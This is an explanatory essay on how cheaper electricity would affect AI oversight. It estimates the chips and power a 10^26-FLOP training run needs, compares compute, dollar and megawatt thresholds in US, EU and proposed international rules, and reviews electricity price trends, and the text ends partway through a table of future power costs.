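# How cheaper energy would change compute thresholds and chokepoints in AI oversight

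## What do energy, computing power and AI oversight have to do with each other?

AI oversight is the work governments do, alone or together, to find out who is building powerful artificial intelligence systems and to hold the builders to conditions. An AI model is software, but training one means running a very long calculation on thousands of specialized processors in a data center, which takes a great deal of electricity. Officials find it easier to count processors, dollars or megawatts than to judge what a model can do, so many oversight schemes start with those counts. If electricity became much cheaper, some of these measures would no longer indicate what they do now, while others would barely be affected.

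A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts it at around 10^26 FLOP for recent frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, that would take about 400 million years. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a whole cluster. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into "H100-equivalents".

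Electricity has the same two kinds of units, one for speed and one for the total. A megawatt measures how fast a site uses energy, and a megawatt-hour is the energy it uses in an hour at one megawatt. The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt covers a little over 800 homes. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts.

### Why overseers watch computing power

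*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for overseeing AI through its hardware. It starts from the fact that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute, so developers have used more of it. The training compute of notable systems doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Companies made up the difference by buying far more chips, which is why a frontier training run is now a large industrial operation that leaves traces.

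Data, algorithms and skilled people matter too. Sastry and colleagues graded compute and these other inputs on four properties that make an input governable. Compute scored "high" on all four, and no other input scored "high" on any.

One property is detectability. Tens of thousands of chips need a building the size of several football fields, cooling equipment, permits and a large power supply, and outsiders can see much of this. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles the database *AI data centers* from satellite images and permits. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites.

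Chips are also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, if only by unplugging the network cable or the power, and two users can't have the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms have neither property. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because a published idea can be copied freely.

Then there is quantifiability, which is simple enough: an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Talent has no such number.

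Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center chips. A government that wants to influence who gets AI chips therefore has only a few firms to deal with.

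Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished models as well, but they think this would come too late for the worst risks. Training needs a lot of hardware in one place, whereas a finished model runs on far fewer chips, so copies can spread to places where nobody will find them.

The case has weaknesses, and its proponents acknowledge most of them. Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, so any fixed number becomes outdated, and some narrow models could be dangerous at low compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that a threshold, a number above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, is imperfect, but defends its use because it easily identifies the systems worth a closer look before anyone has tested them. Detectability is perhaps the weakest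 of the four properties. Some data centers could sit underground or inside other industrial plants, and a satellite image of a building doesn't show what its chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

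### One training run in chips and megawatts

A short calculation can estimate how much electricity a given amount of computing needs, but every step rests on an assumption. The example used here, called the reference run, is a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips.

NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 chip list a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications, which ordinary training doesn't use. Without sparsity, the peak is 989 trillion, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the larger figure would give an estimate of half as many chips as the run needs. Training in an 8-bit format would double the peak speed, but the reference run assumes 16-bit throughout.

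No cluster runs at its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% on 8,192 H100s and 38% in a configuration with 16,384. At the 40% assumed for the reference run, each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

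Ninety days is 2,160 hours. If every chip works the whole time, with no outages, 70 million chip-hours takes about 32,500 chips.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the ordinary processors, memory and network switches in its server draw power too. NVIDIA's datasheet for its eight-chip DGX H100 server gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is about as much as an American household draws. At that rate, the run's 32,500 chips draw 42 megawatts. Over 2,160 hours, they use about 91 gigawatt-hours.

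The 42-megawatt estimate is slightly too high because it assumes servers run at full draw throughout, but it leaves out cooling, which understates the total by more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts the power used by computing equipment to that of the whole facility by multiplying by about 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. That would put the reference run at 51 to 59 megawatts at the utility's meter.

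Utilization is the shakiest of these inputs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56%, though on only 128 H100s, where chips have fewer neighbors to wait for. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Putting those rates into the reference run moves everything:

| Case | Chip-hours | H100 chips | Megawatts | Gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
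| Reference run (40%, 90 days) | 70 million | 32,500 | 42 | 91 |
| Utilization of 56% | 50 million | 23,000 | 30 | 65 |
| Utilization of 21% | 134 million | 62,000 | 80 | 174 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 70 million | 16,000 | 21 | 91 |

In the bottom row, a developer who takes twice as long needs half the chips and half the megawatts but uses the same amount of energy. Changing how long the work takes therefore changes the megawatts required but not the total FLOP.

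Estimates for real models are similar. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and drew 22 megawatts, and that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and drew about 110 megawatts, cooling included. Scaled to 10^26 FLOP, their power draws would be 58 and 31 megawatts, one above the reference run's and one below. A longer training run could by itself explain Grok 3's lower figure.

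The price of electricity is not an input to this calculation, which uses only the number of operations, chip speed, utilization rate, duration and wattage. If the price per megawatt-hour fell by half, or by 95%, the run would still need 32,500 chips and 42 megawatts. Price is needed only to calculate the bill for the 91,000 megawatt-hours, and Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small compared with the cost of the hardware. If power were cheap, a developer might do the run differently, for instance on older chips that waste more electricity, which would raise the wattage but leave the FLOP count unchanged.

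### How much power AI draws now

According to Ostrovsky's summary, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Published figures vary a lot, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025 by taking the total rated power of the chips that manufacturers had sold and multiplying it by 2.5 to account for everything around them. That is what the chips would draw if they all ran at full power at once.

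Estimates of the energy AI actually used are lower. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which relies on the International Energy Agency (IEA), AI-focused data centers consumed about 155 terawatt-hours (155 million megawatt-hours) in 2025. That is an average of about 18 gigawatts, and roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity. The research firm Gartner, as Tom's Hardware reports, counts only AI servers and puts their use at 95 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 175 in 2026. The level of AI's energy use is uncertain by roughly a factor of two, but nobody disputes that it is rising.

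Individual sites have also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment, enough for about 25 reference runs at once. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

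The reference run looks modest by comparison. Its 32,500 chips are about 0.2% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted as delivered worldwide by late 2025. A US site built for that run alone would fall below the cutoff of about 100 megawatts for Epoch AI's map, and Epoch AI says smaller sites are harder to find.

### Energy as a proxy and energy as a chokepoint

Energy can help an overseer in two ways. It can be a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is about. A site that draws 42 megawatts around the clock may be training a frontier model, so an overseer can use power draw to decide where to look. Energy can also be a chokepoint, an input that few parties control and that others cannot easily replace. A developer without 42 megawatts can't do the reference run in 90 days. A fall in the price of energy could weaken either use without weakening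 the other, though people often treat both as the single point that "AI needs a lot of power".

Suppose an inspector keeps a list of every site that draws more than 40 megawatts. If electricity becomes very cheap, businesses that depend on cheap power, such as cryptocurrency miners, build many more sites of that size. This is plausible because crypto mining uses 150 to 200 terawatt-hours a year, according to Our World in Data, which is at least about as much as AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Most of the new entries on the inspector's list then have nothing to do with AI, and power draw becomes a much less useful proxy for AI computing. The grid connection is still a chokepoint, because an AI developer who wants 42 megawatts has to wait for one, now perhaps behind the miners.

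Cheaper energy can also remove a chokepoint while leaving the proxy intact. A developer might have the chips, the building and a working power connection, but keep its cluster off because electricity in its country is so expensive that running it would lose money. If the price falls far enough, the developer can turn the machines on, and price is no longer a chokepoint. Power draw still works as a proxy for compute, because the same run on the same chips draws the same 42 megawatts, which the meter shows.

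The second story is less likely at present. Someone who has paid for 32,500 H100s will seldom leave them idle because of the electricity bill. When energy does hold developers back, the main problem is getting it to the site. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes competition for electricity, grid connections, chips and capital all at once, with US developers turning to on-site gas generators because connecting to the grid is slow. There is some dispute about how tight this constraint is. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and Ostrovsky points out that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

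Both sides of that dispute are talking about time to power, the wait between a project's approval and the first chips running on site. This is separate from the price of electricity and the number of chips a developer can get. Cheaper electricity doesn't remove the need to build substations or increase the supply of chips. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in those chips to last through at least the end of 2027.

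## Which rules use computing power, money or megawatts to decide who is covered?

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold base it on the FLOP used in training. Some bills have used dollars as well, and one in the US Senate uses megawatts. The unit matters because cheaper electricity doesn't affect all three in the same way.

### Computing power

The United States had the first such threshold, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models that used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, the size of the reference run. President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

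The order also required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data center, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 100,000 chips, which would draw roughly 130 megawatts. But the order didn't specify a number format. The H100's peak speed is four times higher in 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, so about 25,000 chips would reach the threshold.

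State legislators kept the 10^26 figure. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. A foundation model has to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a narrow scientific model can fall outside the law however much compute it used. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the total includes compute used for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for some purpose.

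New York and Illinois now use the same threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. Illinois SB 315 became law in 2026. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would write the threshold into federal law.

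The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. On the reference run's assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes 3,250 H100s and about 4 megawatts for 90 days. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

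In the EU, crossing 10^25 mostly shifts the burden of argument to the provider, which can contest the presumption of systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

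The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), and the consolidated text of July 27 still has 10^25.

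The Commission has been able to enforce the rules tied to that number since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than one of 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, used Epoch AI's estimates to count three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are probably too low, since developers often don't publish their compute. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and argues that a threshold set for a handful of systems was never meant to cover so many.

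Whether a model is covered also depends on what counts as training compute. Published estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A model could therefore exceed the EU threshold even if public databases put it below.

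### Money

A dollar threshold can spare small developers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions that cost more than $10 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the compute threshold for these versions at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while CSIS gives 10^25. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

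SB 1047 priced compute at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, so a developer with its own power plant would have had the same official training cost as one that paid full price for electricity. Cheaper power would have lowered that cost only if cloud companies passed the saving on. The reference run takes 70 million chip-hours, so it reaches the bill's $100 million threshold when an H100 rents for about $1.43 an hour.

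The original RAISE Act had a similar test. According to Gluck, a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 FLOP and have a compute cost above $100 million, and the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. The act also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one, if their compute cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks the New York legislators added that clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model from January 2025. Because the clause named only distillation, it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments removed both the $100 million cost floor and the distillation clause.

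New York instead adopted the revenue test from California's SB 53. That law defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Gluck's reading of the text, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but only large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. CSIS describes the law less carefully, as covering only large developers.

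One pending bill, Michigan HB 4668, still relies on training costs alone. It would apply to a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on compute for models in the previous twelve months. CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to final approval.

### Megawatts

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in 2026. It would stop construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centers on their neighbors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

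The bill has two definitions of an AI data center, and a site needs to meet only one. The first covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second covers any site whose maximum power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts, if it also has either equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or liquid cooling that reaches the hardware itself. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus into smaller sites.

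AI hardware easily meets the rack test, since two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers in one rack are enough. The 20-megawatt threshold is about half the power the reference run draws. A site just below it could still complete the run in a little over six months, ignoring cooling, and newer chips would shorten that time.

The Senate bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its energy use and infrastructure needs. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to check the reports. The reports might be more useful to an overseer than the moratorium, since they would cover existing sites.

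The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year, unless they serve only defense or civil protection. About 390 H100s would reach that threshold. The rule applies whatever the machines are doing, so it helps an overseer find large users of power but doesn't show which of them train AI. Energy reporting under the AI Act has moved more slowly. LexisNexis describes a Commission note that put it among the matters to set aside in 2026.

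The US Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, has had more trouble collecting such data. In 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, then dropped the survey within weeks after the industry sued. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the agency did identify 137 mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts a site, well above the Senate bill's threshold.

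### Proposed international agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement on AI. Four of them set numerical thresholds: Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which contains a full draft treaty. No government has adopted any of them, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs doesn't exist yet.

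| Line | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: prohibited above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Training compute: licensed or monitored above | none | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Post-training compute: prohibited above | none | 10^23 FLOP | none | none |
| Computing speed: prohibited above | none | none | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
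| Computing speed: licensed or monitored above | none | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The prohibitions on training set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow the reference run and several larger ones. A limit of 10^24 would stop a developer at a hundredth of the reference run, and it would have made some existing models illegal to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

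The proposal also sets a strict limit on hardware, under which no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. At 40% utilization, they would take about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, the level at which a developer would have to ask for approval. The limit would therefore make a prohibited run on a single small cluster very slow, but smaller unapproved runs would still be feasible.

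Aguirre's proposal counts the compute used to train a larger model toward the total for any model distilled from its data. This could help with the distillation problem in New York, because a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by making a small copy of a big model. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s also applies to running a finished model, which the laws above don't restrict by computing speed.

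None of the four proposals uses dollars or megawatts as a threshold. Scher and colleagues would monitor power consumption, but only as one of several ways to find chips.

### Which thresholds depend on the price of electricity

Cheaper electricity can affect a threshold directly, by changing the number used in the rule for the same training run or site. It can also affect a threshold indirectly, when that number stays the same for any given site but people build or equip sites differently because power is cheap. The table sorts the rules by these two effects.

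| Rule | What it measures | Status | Effect of cheaper electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | FLOP and training cost | Vetoed in 2024 | Direct |
| RAISE Act, original version | FLOP and training cost | Replaced in March 2026 | Direct |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Spending on compute | Pending in mid-2026 | Direct |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | AI use at scale, or megawatts plus rack power or liquid cooling | Introduced, not passed | Indirect |
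| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Kilowatts of computing equipment | In force | Indirect |
| Executive Order 14110 | FLOP, and FLOP/s for clusters | Revoked in 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | FLOP, with exceptions both ways | Enforceable since August 2026 | None |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | FLOP, with a revenue test for stricter duties | Enacted | None |
| Great American AI Act | FLOP | Draft | None |
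| The four international proposals | FLOP, FLOP/s or number of chips | Proposals | None |

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a new model to exceed both a FLOP threshold and a training-cost threshold, so the direct effect of cheaper electricity could only have been to take models out of their scope. A run that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $101 million might have dropped out after a small fall in cloud prices. Such cases would be rare if electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Michigan's bill has no FLOP threshold, but the direct effect of cheaper electricity on its two spending tests would also be to narrow coverage.

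Cheaper power could indirectly widen or narrow the coverage of the megawatt rules. The Senate bill's second definition doesn't require a site to do any AI work, so it could also cover some of the cryptocurrency mines that cheap power attracts. Some miners cool their machines by submerging them in liquid, and a mine above 20 megawatts that did this would legally be an AI data center. An AI developer might avoid the same definition by using air cooling and putting fewer servers in each rack, so that a large site met neither engineering test. Air cooling usually takes more electricity than liquid cooling, but that matters less when electricity is cheap. The "at scale" definition might still cover the site if regulators could establish what it was doing.

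Even where the table lists "None", cheaper power could change the number of regulated models. If it let developers afford longer training runs, more models would cross 10^26 FLOP. The rule would still be working as intended, because those models would have used more compute. Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a fixed FLOP threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years and would drop below the American threshold, regardless of electricity prices.

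Electricity prices barely affect a company's revenue, but a new developer with cheap power and generous investors could train a very large model before reaching the revenue test's threshold of $500 million a year. California would require that developer to publish a transparency report, but not a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

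## Is electricity getting cheaper, and what would a steep fall look like?

Both electricity and building new power plants got more expensive in the United States in 2026. Solar power still costs far less than it did in 2009, battery costs are at a record low by one global measure, and some newer technologies might eventually be cheaper than either. But cheaper solar farms don't necessarily lower electricity bills, because "the price of electricity" can refer to three different amounts.

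### Levelized cost, wholesale price and delivered price

The levelized cost of a power plant is the average cost per megawatt-hour of building and running it over its life. An analyst adds up construction, fuel, maintenance, taxes and the return investors expect, then divides by the plant's lifetime output, discounting both totals so that later years count for less. The result is the constant price at which the plant would just pay for itself.

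The investment bank Lazard's annual comparison of power plants, *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), gives the example of a 300-megawatt wind farm. The farm runs at 55% of its maximum output on average, so it produces about 1.4 million megawatt-hours a year. Its $342 million of debt covers 60% of the construction cost, so the farm costs $570 million to build. At $36.70 per megawatt-hour, it earns $53 million a year and initially spends about $7 million of that on operations. Nearly all the rest goes to lenders, owners and the tax authorities.

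Interest rates therefore matter a great deal. If the overall cost of capital fell from 7.7% to 4.2%, Lazard's average for solar would drop from $69 to $53, and its average for nuclear from $215 to $130.

The wholesale price is what generators receive for the energy they sell to the grid. In most organized US markets, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every plant the price set by the last one it needs. That plant often burns gas, so a new solar farm with a levelized cost of $40 doesn't bring the market price down to $40. In the US Energy Information Administration's outlook to 2050, *AEO2026 Narrative* (2026), electricity prices closely follow gas prices.

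Levelized cost also doesn't account for when a plant produces its power. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) puts onshore wind at $57 and solar at $58 for plants that open in 2031, but EIA expects developers to add far more wind than solar that year. Solar farms in one region all produce most at midday, which pushes down the price when they have the most to sell.

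A data center pays the delivered price, which includes the wholesale price, the cost of transmission lines and a capacity charge that pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM (2026), which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., set its latest capacity price at $325 per megawatt per day. A site that draws one megawatt around the clock uses 24 megawatt-hours a day, so the charge adds about $13.50 per megawatt-hour.

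Households also pay for local distribution networks. According to Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy*, EIA projects that they will pay 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026. That is $170 per megawatt-hour, more than three times the wholesale price. Large industrial customers usually pay much less than households, but they still pay more than the wholesale price.

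Wind and solar power also need firming, which means paying for backup to cover the hours when they produce little. Lazard estimates this cost from each grid operator's rating of how much a plant can contribute when supply is tightest. In PJM's region, a solar farm gets credit for 12% of its capacity, and paying for backup for the other 88% raises its cost from $86 to $123 per megawatt-hour. In Texas, firming raises the cost of solar from $73 to $135. Adding the full capacity charge to these figures would partly count the same backup twice. The estimates also assume that the backup comes from the wider grid, so they don't cover the harder problem of supplying one data center around the clock from its own solar farm.

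### Prices and costs in 2025 and 2026

EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (October 2026) forecasts an average US wholesale price of $52 per megawatt-hour in 2026, up 11% from 2025. EIA attributes the rise mainly to extreme weather, including a severe winter storm and an unusually hot summer, so some of it may be temporary. The average gas price barely changed. EIA expects electricity prices to rise 41% in PJM's region and fall 23% at the main trading hub in the Northwest.

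The cost of new plants has risen for longer. The table shows Lazard's averages, which exclude subsidies, next to EIA's projections, which include any tax credits a plant would receive.

| Dollars per megawatt-hour | Lazard, 2021 | Lazard, 2025 | Lazard, 2026 | EIA, plants opening in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar farm | 36 | 58 | 69 | 58 |
| Onshore wind | 38 | 61 | 68 | 57 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 60 | 78 | 90 | 77 |
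| Four-hour battery | 182 | 185 | 251 | 153 |

A combined-cycle plant is the most efficient kind of gas plant because it uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to make more electricity. Lazard puts its cost at a 15-year high and expects it to rise further, since developers of plants due after 2028 are getting quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the turbines alone will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times their 2019 price. Turbines also have long delivery times.

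For its gas estimate, EIA assumes that a 2024 federal rule limits how many hours new gas plants can run unless they capture their carbon dioxide. Without the rule, which the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal in 2025, the estimate falls from $77 to $56 because owners could spread construction costs over more hours.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, also found the cost of gas turbines at a record high in early 2026, but it found batteries at a record low. Lazard's average for a four-hour battery rose by more than a third in a year. The two reports are compatible, and much of the difference comes from the year and region each covers. BloombergNEF's benchmark is global and reflects 2025, when Lazard's figures were also much lower. Lazard's cheapest projects cost $115 that year and $210 in 2026. Lazard covers the United States, where new tariffs have cut buyers off from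 much of the cheap Chinese supply. Its method also raises the figure, because it assumes that investors put up 80% of the money themselves and expect a 12% return, and it counts the electricity used for charging.

Capacity is scarce too, at least in PJM's region. In July 2026, PJM's auction for the year starting in mid-2028 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction, which fell about 6,500 megawatts short, was the first to miss the target across the whole region. PJM would still have a reserve margin of 14.7%, so the shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain. But the price reached its legal cap of $325 per megawatt-day. Without the cap, it would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At that price, capacity would have added about $23 to the cost of each megawatt-hour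 for a constant load.

High prices have not yet brought in much new supply. PJM (2025) reported that the capacity price was already $269.92 for 2025–26 and $329.17 for 2026–27. Yet the July 2026 auction brought in only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, while the forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Howland (2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who concluded that the current system fails to bring new capacity online.

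EIA's long-run projections give little reason to expect cheaper electricity. Synapse Energy compared the 2026 outlook with the 2025 edition and found higher projected electricity prices for households, businesses and industry. In most scenarios, EIA expects gas to rise from about $3.50 per million British thermal units to between $5 and $6 in the early 2030s.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) also models a future with cheaper clean technology, in which the construction and fixed running costs of solar, wind, batteries, geothermal and nuclear plants fall to 40% below the main projection by 2050. The saving would be large, but it would take 25 years and apply to the plants rather than to the delivered price of electricity.

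### What could still produce a steep fall?

A steep fall here means the delivered price drops by at least half within about ten years. Halving the wholesale price would bring it to $26 per megawatt-hour. Lazard estimates that running an existing plant costs $26 to $36 for nuclear, $32 to $51 for combined-cycle gas and $34 to $69 for coal. At an average price of $26, most of these plants would lose money on the power they sold. New solar farms couldn't replace them at that price, because even the cheapest cost $40 without subsidies.

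Cheaper gas alone wouldn't make electricity prices fall steeply. Gas costs about $3.50 now, and it falls below $3 in EIA's most favorable supply scenario, in which new wells yield 50% more than in the main projection. Even if the energy were free, customers would still have to pay for capacity and transmission lines. A steep fall would require much cheaper technology or government subsidies.

The history of solar power is the best reason to expect generating technology to get cheaper. Lazard's average estimate of the cost of electricity from a large solar farm fell 90%, from $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 to $36 in 2021. Analysts often describe such declines with a learning rate, the percentage by which a product's cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. If the starting cost is C and the learning rate is L, the cost after n doublings is C × (1 − L)^n.

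Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and the learning rate is 20%, roughly the figure usually given for panels over the long run. The cost falls to $80 after one doubling of cumulative production, $64 after two and $51 after three. By then, manufacturers have made eight times as many panels as at the start. The cost halves in a little over nine years if each doubling takes three years, and in about thirty if each takes ten. Doublings get harder as an industry grows, because each one requires factories to make as many panels as they have made in their entire history.

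Panels are also only part of the cost of a solar farm. If they make up a quarter of it and nothing else gets cheaper, halving their price lowers the total by an eighth. The rest goes on things like land, labor, cables and interest, which don't reliably get cheaper as factories gain experience. This helps explain how Lazard's average solar cost could nearly double between 2021 and 2026, a rise Lazard attributes to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply-chain problems. A learning rate describes a past pattern, and rising costs elsewhere can outweigh the savings from learning for years.

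Learning might also make nuclear power cheaper, but the evidence is thin. Lazard cites industry experts who think the second of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about 30% less than the first. Lazard's estimates are $255 per megawatt-hour for the first and $175 for the second. Going from one reactor to two is one doubling, and if each further doubling saved another 30%, the cost would fall to about $42 per megawatt-hour after 32 reactors. However, this extrapolates from a single pair of reactors at the same site, where the second crew had just seen the first crew's mistakes.

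The table compares the main candidates. Except for solar with batteries, the current costs are estimates for plants that developers haven't yet built at scale.

| Source of power | Cost now, per megawatt-hour | Claimed future cost | Who claims it | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | $61–156 (Lazard) | $94 | EIA | 2031 |
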